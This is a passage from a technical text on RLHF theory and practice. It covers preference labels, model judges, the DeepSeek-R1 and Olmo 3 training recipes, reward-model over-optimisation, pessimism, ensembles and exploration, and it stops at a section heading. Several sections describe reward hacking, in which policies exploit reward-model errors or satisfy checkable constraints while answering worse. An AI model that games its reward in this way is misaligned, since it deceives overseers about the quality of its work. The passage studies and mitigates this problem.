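Preferences contain less information than rewards, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this often doesn't make learning harder. They place an interface between a standard RL algorithm and the rater. The algorithm requests a reward for each rollout, as it would from an environment, and the interface produces one from the rater's preferences.

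1. At the start, it runs a random policy once to get a baseline rollout, $\tau_0$, and lists every candidate reward function.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a rollout τ, the interface looks for a stored answer and returns it if there is one.
3. Otherwise it computes the gap between τ and $\tau_0$ under every remaining candidate. If all the gaps nearly agree, it returns one of them without asking the rater.
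4. If they differ too much, the rater compares τ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting σ. With the logistic function, 73 wins out of 100 become a reward of about 1.
5. It then discards the candidates that fit the answers so far too poorly.

To find a policy within ε of the best, this procedure needs exactly as many rollouts as the RL algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most

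$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The quantity $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of mistakes a learner might make before it has pinned down the reward function. α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in the rewards that the RL algorithm can tolerate. The number of rollouts doesn't appear, so a slow RL algorithm needs more rollouts but not necessarily more labels.

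The bound on comparisons can still be large, however. For a tabular MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Wang, Liu and Jin's bound on comparisons is larger than their bound on rollouts by a factor of $|S||A|/(\alpha^2 H)$, where $H$ is the length of a rollout. The interface saves labels when the reward is much simpler than the environment, which isn't the case when every cell of the table has a separate reward. With the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha$ also shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows, which increases this factor.

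Step 4 needs many independent answers to the same question, and a single rater would probably repeat their first answer. Wang, Liu and Jin raise this objection to extending their method to rankings of several rollouts, but it also applies to the basic method unless different people answer.

They also explain why the usual order of RLHF, training a complete reward model before any RL, can be inefficient in a general environment. Without a good initial dataset, collecting rollouts that cover everything the reward model must judge is an exploration problem at least as hard as the RL itself. Language models partly avoid this problem because the fine-tuned model already produces reasonable responses for raters to compare.

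### When comparisons can't identify the best policy

The guarantee assumes that σ, the curve that links reward gaps to win rates, is known. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if σ is unknown, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy.

In their example, outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in about 90%. The logistic curve explains these rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing curve explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now suppose the policy can choose outcome 2 for certain or take a gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the two sets recommend different actions. (The printed proof has the two chances the other way round, which would make the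 certain outcome better in both cases.)

A second example uses raters who never make a mistake. They always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and both to outcome 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these labels, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, while outcome 2 is worth 0 under both, so the labels don't determine whether the gamble is better than outcome 2. Perfectly consistent labels give only the order of the outcomes. Noise in real labels makes the distances between rewards measurable.

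The order of the rewards would be enough if every action had a known outcome and the aim were only to pick the best response. RLHF needs the differences between rewards even for single responses, because the KL-regularised optimum depends on them. In the first example, with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal odds of outcome 1 against outcome 2 are about 4,800 to 1 under the logistic rewards and 7 to 1 under the other rewards. Tuning β can correct for an overall change of scale, but not for a curve of the wrong shape.

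### Preferences that no reward function fits

Sometimes there's no hidden reward to find. Suppose three raters rank three responses from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but in the pooled labels A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. No reward function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison. Individuals can also have circular preferences, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed experimentally in 1969.

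Wang, Liu and Jin replace the optimal policy in such cases with the *von Neumann winner*, a concept from game theory and the theory of voting. It is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\; \tau' \sim \pi'}\left[M(\tau, \tau')\right]$$

where $M(\tau,\tau')$ is the probability that a rater prefers τ to τ′. Such a policy always exists, if it may choose at random, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example it picks A, B and C with equal probability. Against A, say, it wins half of the ties with A itself, a third of the comparisons with B and two thirds of those with C, which averages to one half.

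When raters judge only the final state, such as whether a robot has left a kitchen clean, two copies of a standard algorithm can find this policy by playing against each other. Each copy acts in a separate instance of the environment, and a rater compares the two results. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. The algorithm must handle rewards that change from round to round, because its opponent is also learning. MTPO, the method for training on whole conversations, also doesn't use a reward model.

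The von Neumann winner isn't always the policy with the highest average reward, even when a reward function exists. If outcomes are partly random, a policy can win most comparisons by a little and lose the rest by a lot, which can give it a lower average reward than the policies it usually beats. When transitions are deterministic and a reward function fits the preferences, the von Neumann winner does have the highest average reward.

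### Judges, rubrics and checking programs

Many teams never collect human labels. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and many newcomers use AI feedback instead. A *model judge* is a language model that evaluates one or more responses. It can label pairs for a reward model or supply the reward directly during RL. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each of the 66,000 pairs for DeepSeek-R1 four times, with the two responses in random order because judges tend to favour one position. It kept only pairs with a clear average difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset.

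A *rubric* gives the judge a list of criteria, such as whether an answer to a medical question mentions the main side effects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) treats rubrics as a special case of a judge that reasons before it decides, since such a judge can work out suitable criteria itself.

A checking program may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which a rule-based mathematics checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. (These were only the disagreements, so the figure doesn't give the overall accuracy of either.)

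Programs can also produce preference labels. In Lambert's example, a user requests a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with g. A model writes one poem with this constraint in the prompt and another without it, and the first is labeled as preferred. Training on such pairs is preference-based in form, but the label reflects a rule rather than anyone's taste.

### How training recipes combine rewards

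DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based rewards for most of its RL and used preference-based rewards only near the end. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the process. Training with rule-based rewards alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's writing was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

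R1's training began with fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The first RL stage used rule-based rewards and a bonus for keeping to one language, and was followed by another round of fine-tuning. The second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* says this was because more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. In those 400 steps, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, assessed both the reasoning and the summary.

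Ai2 put preference training earlier in Olmo 3, its open model family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three stages for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and RL with mostly verifiable rewards. They found that RL produced larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO trial runs at all the learning rates tested took about 18 hours in total, but an unstable computing cluster spread the stage over several days. RL ran for 750 steps, and Ai2 later extended it to 2,300 to make Olmo 3.1. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage.

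| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (constraints that a program can check) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judge compares chat responses) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO added 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, and the long RL run erased that gain. On IFBench, DPO lowered the score slightly and RL nearly doubled it. Each method therefore helped most on the benchmark that resembles its source of reward. The AlpacaEval drop is too large to be noise, since repeated runs vary by only about 1.2 points, but RL doesn't always lower the score. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose slightly during RL, from 50.6 to 52.1. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a related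 problem in three pairs of Olmo 3 models. After RL, the models met more of the checkable constraints but answered the underlying requests less well.

Aggarwal and colleagues first train a language model with verifiable rewards to judge responses, then train the policy using that judge's comparisons of several responses as the reward. Preferences therefore play a much larger role than in R1, which used them only in its last 400 steps. The researchers argue that an ordinary reward model is easy to exploit because it outputs a score without reasoning, and that a judge that reasons should be harder to exploit. In their experiments, this method beat both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and RL with rule-based checks, on mathematics and physics problems as well as on instructions with no checkable answer. Training the judge on-policy also worked better than prompting a larger model to judge.

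## The reward model compared with the learned models of model-based RL

A reward model and a learned model of the environment have the same job: each gives cheap predictions of something that would be slow or expensive to measure. Model-based RL usually learns the transitions. RLHF already knows its transitions, so it learns the reward instead. (The division isn't strict, since some model-based methods learn the reward along with the transitions.)

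### How optimisation finds a model's errors

Any network fitted to limited data overestimates some actions and underestimates others. Training makes the actions with the highest predicted reward more common, and these include a disproportionate share of the overestimated ones. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top score will be about 3.2 points too high on average. With 10 responses, it will be about 1.5 points too high, so the expected error in the top score grows with the number of responses searched.

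In model-based RL, this is usually called *model exploitation*. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots entirely inside a transition model fitted to a fixed dataset. Without safeguards, performance on the actual tasks at first rose to about the level of some earlier offline methods. In three of the four tasks, it could then fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. The same rise and fall occurs in RLHF, where it is called over-optimisation.

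### Correction from the environment

Many model-based methods repeatedly collect new data from the environment and refit the model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this loop in MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which updates the policy on rollouts generated by the model.

Suppose a thermostat's transition model wrongly predicts that one minute of heating per hour keeps the room at 70°F. The policy adopts this schedule and the room gets cold. By exploiting the model's error, the policy has produced temperature readings that contradict the prediction, and refitting the model on those readings corrects it.

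A frozen reward model isn't corrected during training the way a learned dynamics model is when it is updated on real transitions. If the reward model overrates answers that begin by praising the question, it gives each new one a high score, and the policy writes more of them. Collecting new labels during training can provide a weaker correction, because a real transition shows the whole outcome of an action, while a label records only a fallible choice between two responses.

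RLHF with a frozen reward model is therefore closer to offline model-based RL, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that a model's errors in unfamiliar states can lead an online learner to explore those states and correct the errors, but can do lasting harm offline.

### Short rollouts

Small errors in a transition model accumulate, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Janner and colleagues limit this by starting imagined rollouts from real recorded states and stopping them after $k$ steps. They bound the amount by which the predicted return can exceed the true one:

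$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^{k}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the transition model's error under the current policy. Longer rollouts increase the last term because they rely more on the model, but they reduce the first two because they move further from the old policy's states towards those the new policy would reach.

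An earlier version of the bound assumed that model error grows quickly as the policy changes, which made $k=0$, or not using the model at all, the best choice. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grows and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified rollouts of a few steps.

In the MBPO experiments, the best schedule for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at 1 step retained much of the benefit, while 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what the model-free algorithm it builds on achieved in 3 million. Model exploitation also largely disappeared, since the model tended to underestimate the real return across the tasks.

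A single-turn RLHF task already has a rollout length of one, and its prompts are always real, so both terms for outdated states in the bound vanish. Reward hacking still occurs because short rollouts stop errors from accumulating across steps but don't restrict the search within a step. An action in Hopper is a few joint forces, whereas an action in RLHF is a whole response, one of perhaps 10^500, and some of these may have very large scoring errors.

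The two methods also differ in how much real feedback they retain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that MBPO's updates often use 5 to 20 times as many imagined transitions as real ones, and that the real ones guard against model bias. In the usual RLHF recipe, the reward model supplies every reward during policy optimisation. Short rollouts matter more directly when the policy converses with a simulated user, because the simulator is a learned transition model.

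### Penalties for uncertainty

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) makes the policy pay for visiting places where the transition model may be wrong. If $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error for an action, MOPO replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return under this penalised reward in the learned model never exceeds its true return. Raising the penalised return therefore raises a lower bound on the true return. Judging each policy by a cautious estimate of its value in this way is called *pessimism*.

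The multiplier λ is large because a wrong prediction affects every later state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99. An error of 0.01 at every step then gives a total penalty of 99, while the highest possible return is 100.

A reward model's error affects one score. If that error is at most $u(x,y)$, then for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(x,y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_\phi(x,y) - u(x,y)\right]$$

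with no multiplier. An error of 0.01 on every response changes the average reward by at most 0.01. This is the main advantage of RLHF in the comparison, but it depends on $u$ being small. The effect of a wrong transition can't exceed the range of possible returns, while a reward network can overrate a strange response by almost any amount.

The inequality also implies that a policy maximising $r_\phi - u$ has an expected true reward at most $2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]$ below that of any other policy π. Pessimism therefore needs the labels to determine rewards accurately only for good responses, and large errors on bad responses do no harm. MOPO has the same guarantee with the extra factor λ.

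In practice, no one knows an exact limit on the error. MOPO trains an *ensemble*, which is several networks fitted to the same task. Each network predicts a next state and a standard deviation, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation as $u$. MOReL trains four networks from different random starting weights and measures how far apart their predictions are. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout enters a "HALT" state and receives a large negative reward from then on. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, the predicted value under this rule never substantially exceeded the real one.

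Neither method can make up for missing data. MOReL reached a return of 3,663 on a four-legged robot with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one. MOPO's penalty can also lower performance. On one Hopper dataset, where 100 is roughly expert performance, MOPO scored 24, the same method without the penalty scored 56, and copying the recorded actions scored 112. However, the runs without the penalty varied widely.

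*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

### Why the KL penalty is only a partial match

The KL penalty also keeps a policy near familiar behaviour, but it measures distance from the reference policy and does not account for where the reward model is accurate. An excellent response and a nonsensical one receive the same penalty if the reference policy gave them the same probability and training raises both probabilities equally. A response that the reward model overrates receives little penalty if it was already common under the reference policy.

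In offline RL, the closest counterparts to RLHF's KL penalty are methods that keep the policy near the one that collected the data. Yu and colleagues compared several of these with MOPO, a model-based method, on a task where the data came from a robot that had learned to run but the new reward was for jumping. The best recorded rollout scored 1,809. The best of the methods that stayed near the data averaged 1,070, and MOPO averaged 4,017. MOPO's penalty is based on model error, so the policy could leave the data where the model still predicted well.

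In RLHF, however, the KL penalty also preserves what the starting model could already do, and replacing it completely with an uncertainty penalty would lose that benefit.

### A case where the most likely reward fails

Reward models are usually fitted by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a policy trained on these rewards can fail no matter how many labels there are, even when a pessimistic policy would succeed with the same data.

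Their example has one prompt and four possible responses, here called A to D. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A has both, B has only the first, C has neither, and D has only the second. Of the $n$ labels, $n-1$ compare A with B, and one compares B with C.

A and B differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine its weight accurately. The first weight depends on one label, which compares B with C. B is one point worse than C, but the rater prefers B with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When that happens, the fit makes the first weight as large as the limits on the weights allow, about 1.36 in this example. The table shows the result when $n$ is large.

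| Response | True reward | Maximum-likelihood reward if B beats C | Lowest reward that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

A policy that optimizes the maximum-likelihood rewards chooses A and gets one point less than it would with D. This happens 27% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.27. Collecting a million more comparisons of A with B wouldn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1 on the average loss. The pessimistic policy chooses D, because D has the highest value in the last column. Its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

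For a single prompt, the general formula for the pessimistic score is, up to a constant,

$$\hat\theta^\top \phi(y) \;-\; f_n\,\sqrt{\big(\phi(y)-v\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\phi(y)-v\big)}$$

where $\phi(y)$ lists the response's features, $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, and $f_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The matrix Σ records how much the labelled pairs differed in each feature. (If they never differed in some feature, a small addition to Σ makes it invertible.) The vector $v$ holds the features of a baseline response, because labels reveal only differences between rewards. With C as the baseline, the square root is about 1 for D and about $\sqrt{n}$ for A. D's penalty therefore disappears as labels accumulate, while A's stays constant.

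D never appears in a label, but pessimism still favours it because the comparisons of A with B determine the value of its only feature. A KL penalty would work against D if the reference policy generated responses at the rates at which they appear in the labels. That policy would almost always produce A or B, the two worst responses, and never D, so the penalty for moving to D would be infinite.

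Zhu and colleagues nevertheless treat the penalty in InstructGPT as a rough form of pessimism, and say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for it. Treating it this way is reasonable when the reference policy already writes good responses often. They also note that their method may not be directly usable with a neural reward model. Their bound for nonlinear rewards contains an error term that doesn't vanish with more labels.

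### Reward-model ensembles

Ensembles are a practical substitute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels. The five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance penalty has the same form as MOPO's.

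Suppose four of the five models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 0. Another response gets 1.5 from all five models, so it scores 1.5 under every rule. Only the mean ranks the first response higher, because a single large error can raise it.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

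One set of tests used *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $n$ up to 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimisation did not appear with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

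With PPO, the ensemble's two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward.

This design can't detect mistakes in the gold model, because it treats that model's scores as correct. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for errors that whole ensembles share. They tested ensembles in RL and in choosing among finished responses. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds outperformed single reward models, but some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because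 all the members made similar errors.

Disagreement between networks mainly reveals errors caused by too little data, since each network extrapolates differently where data is missing. If raters consistently favour long answers, five networks trained on their labels will all learn that preference. The variance of their predictions is then close to zero, and the minimum is about as inflated as the mean. Transition models are less exposed to this problem because they are trained on measured outcomes instead of opinions.

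Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three output layers to one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters. This ensemble performed about as well as three separate reward models when scored by a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters. It needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three.

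*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several further variants. One averages the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions to make scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. Others use a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each input to a few specialised parts, but this generally makes scoring slower. *UMM-RM* proposes merging the experts. It also notes that a single reward model, even a strengthened one, can inherit systematic biases. These designs reduce the computation needed for uncertainty estimates or make the estimates more varied, but they can't supply information that is missing from the labels.

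### Objective mismatch

A learned model is trained to predict recorded data, but its purpose is to produce a good policy. The gap between these two aims is called *objective mismatch*, and it means that a model with better average predictions may yield a worse policy.

In Zhu and colleagues' example with 1,000 labels, only one comparison in 1,000 involves B and C. Predicting the wrong winner for that pair lowers accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind by about 0.05 percentage points, but it lowers the policy's reward by one point. Conversely, a reward model that halves every reward gap between responses predicts the labels less well, but it still ranks the responses correctly, and halving β compensates for the change of scale.

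Janner and colleagues found a related effect with transition models. Their Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on rollouts that long gave worse policies than training on shorter ones. In RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising a policy for one reward model may not improve its score under another trained on the same data. Two reward models that fit the labels about equally well can therefore give different scores to the responses that optimisation produces.

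The reward model's accuracy still matters, as Coste and colleagues obtained higher gold rewards with larger reward models and with more labels, and ensembles increased both gains. But accuracy on the reference policy's responses is an incomplete test, because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that are rare among them. A better test compares the reward model's scores with new judgements of responses from a policy trained with it.

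## Exploration when feedback is a preference label

A bandit learner explores by trying an action and seeing its reward. Preference-based training has two similar searches, but only one yields new information about what people prefer.

One search takes place during policy optimisation, when the policy samples many responses and training reinforces those that score well under an already fitted reward model. Suppose one answer in 10,000 takes an approach that raters would love but that resembles nothing in the labelled data. PPO may well sample it, because scoring each response takes little compute and training can therefore include many of them. But the answer's score depends on how the reward model extrapolates, and sampling more responses can't correct that extrapolation.

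The other search is for responses worth labelling. It ends with a rater comparing two responses, and the result can change the reward model. This search uses labels and the search under a fixed reward model uses computation, so theorists count the two separately.

### Passive exploration and coverage

The simplest way to find responses to label is to sample them from the current policy, as online DPO does. In each round, the policy generates two responses to a new prompt, a rater picks the better one, and DPO refits the policy to all the labels so far. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this *passive exploration*, because all the variety comes from the policy's randomness. *Active exploration* seeks responses, or pairs of responses, whose labels would be informative.

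Passive exploration works when good responses turn up by chance often enough. The *coverage coefficient* measures how often that is:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π* is the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. If we knew the rewards, we could sample from π* by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping only some of them, a technique called rejection sampling. On the prompt with the worst coverage, we would need $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws on average for each response kept.

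In the form that Foster and colleagues give it, the lower bound for online DPO is

$$\text{labels needed} \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and the symbol ≳ hides constants. This is a worst-case result, so some problems with a given coverage are easier. The second term is a ceiling. The closed form for π* makes the ratio of probabilities equal to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, which can't exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ when rewards are never negative.

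Suppose a prompt has one good response with a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, so the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 22{,}026}{0.9999 + 0.0001 \times 22{,}026} \approx 0.69$$

and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 6,900. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column gives the loss, in reward minus penalty, from never finding the response and staying with the reference policy.

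| β | Probability of the good response under π* | $C_{\text{cov}}$ | Loss from not exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 0.999 | 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 6,900 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 146 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 7 | 0.0002 |

A strong KL penalty reduces the need to explore by keeping the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the coverage coefficient by a factor of 47. Finding the good response still takes 10,000 draws from the reference policy on average, but the optimal policy now produces it only 1.5% of the time, so missing it makes almost no difference.

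With a weak penalty, passive exploration can fail for a very long time. Xie and colleagues prove this for a problem with two responses, one of which is very rare under the reference policy. Every policy that online DPO produces can remain at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, and the probability of this doesn't vanish as β shrinks. That is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01, but only six when β = 0.05. The result holds even though online DPO trains on on-policy data, and the same argument covers offline DPO.

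Finding the response once isn't enough either. In the example above, the first label goes against the response 27% of the time, and training on that label makes the response even rarer. A checking program would have identified it at the first attempt.

### Optimism as a change to the DPO loss

Many bandit algorithms explore through *optimism*. They choose the action with the highest plausible reward given the data so far. If the action is good, the learner benefits immediately, and if not, the result corrects the estimate.

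Xie and colleagues brought this principle to preference training with XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), which adds one term to the online DPO loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i} L_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}(\theta)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is a response to prompt $x_i$ sampled from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The first sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy produces, which leaves more probability for other responses. The second sum is the usual DPO loss over the labelled pairs, and it counteracts the first where the labels favour the reference policy's responses.

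This is optimism because, for a response of known reward, a lower probability under π* implies that more reward is available elsewhere. The highest value that any policy can reach on a prompt, counting the KL penalty, is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which equals the reward of any response minus $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the worked example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every ordinary response by 0.31, which implies a best value of −0.1 × ln 0.31, or about 0.12. A policy that multiplied those probabilities by 0.1 would imply a best value of 0.23, which is too optimistic, and labels on its new responses would correct it.

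XPO's guarantee replaces coverage with *coverability*, which measures the same ratio for every policy in the class but against the best possible distribution of data instead of the reference policy. With two responses, coverability is never more than 2, because a distribution that picks each half the time covers both. This holds however rare the good one is under the reference policy. After $T$ rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most proportional to

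$$e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\text{coverability}}{T}}$$

apart from logarithms and factors that grow slowly with the rewards. The number of labels no longer grows exponentially with $1/\beta$, although it still does with $R_{\max}$.

XPO also forms pairs differently, drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

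### Saving labels without saving computation

The bonus in XPO makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may settle on a poor solution, and the guarantee assumes that it doesn't. Foster and colleagues asked whether any method could use both few labels and little computation. They studied policies that reweight the reference probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of $d$ features. Training such a policy resembles training only the last layer of a language model. Their learner receives numerical rewards, but their main algorithm works with pairs of responses and extends to preference labels.

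They prove that learning from few labels doesn't require good coverage, but that coverage affects the minimum computation needed. When rewards are at most 1 and there are enough features, any learner must sample at least about $\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\, e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$ responses, unless it gets feedback on at least an eighth as many responses as exist. The proof uses a problem with one valuable response that the reference policy rarely produces. The learner can either sample from the reference policy until that response appears, or search for parameters that make it common, which takes exponentially many attempts as $d$ grows. This lower bound assumes that every response comes from the model, so it doesn't apply if a person writes the missing answer.

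*SpannerSampling*, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, comes close to this floor while keeping the number of labels small:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy without requesting any feedback.
2. For each pair, it computes $\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features and Σ records the differences already tested. A large value means that the reward gap is still uncertain.
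3. It requests feedback on a pair only if this value exceeds a threshold, then moves to the next prompt.
4. After this phase, it fits the rewards and explores with new pairs. One response comes from the reference policy and the other from an improved policy, which it imitates by rejection sampling. It ignores estimated reward gaps that are still too uncertain.

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues subtracts the same quantity from the estimated reward. In their example, nearly all the labels compare A with B. If Σ starts as the identity matrix, 99 of these comparisons reduce the uncertainty of that pair from 1 to 0.1, while the uncertainty of B and C stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, SpannerSampling would stop requesting labels for A and B after three labels and would request one for B and C as soon as the reference policy produced that pair.

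The number of labels grows with $d^2$ and doesn't depend on coverage, but the number of sampled responses is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. The final policy is also a rejection sampler, so even after training it needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ drafts for every answer. In the worked example with β = 0.1, that is thousands of drafts.

Foster and colleagues also prove that changing only the training objective cannot match this. They call exploration *proper* when every response sent for feedback is an ordinary sample from some policy in the class, as in online DPO and XPO. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no proper method can guarantee both few labels and a running time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. In the proof, every policy almost always produces useless responses unless its parameters nearly solve a hard logic puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle by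 filtering samples from the reference policy. The result doesn't show that XPO fails on real language models, whose responses needn't encode such puzzles.

Exploring a response step by step can reduce the minimum computation needed. Suppose a correct proof has 20 steps and the reference policy gets each one right half the time. It writes the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be about a million, even though the ratio at each step is only 2. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that restarts from partial responses and learns the last step first, so its computation depends on the ratio for single steps. However, it requires the optimal policy to have a simple form at every step, which simple rewards for whole responses don't guarantee.

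### The choice of a partner

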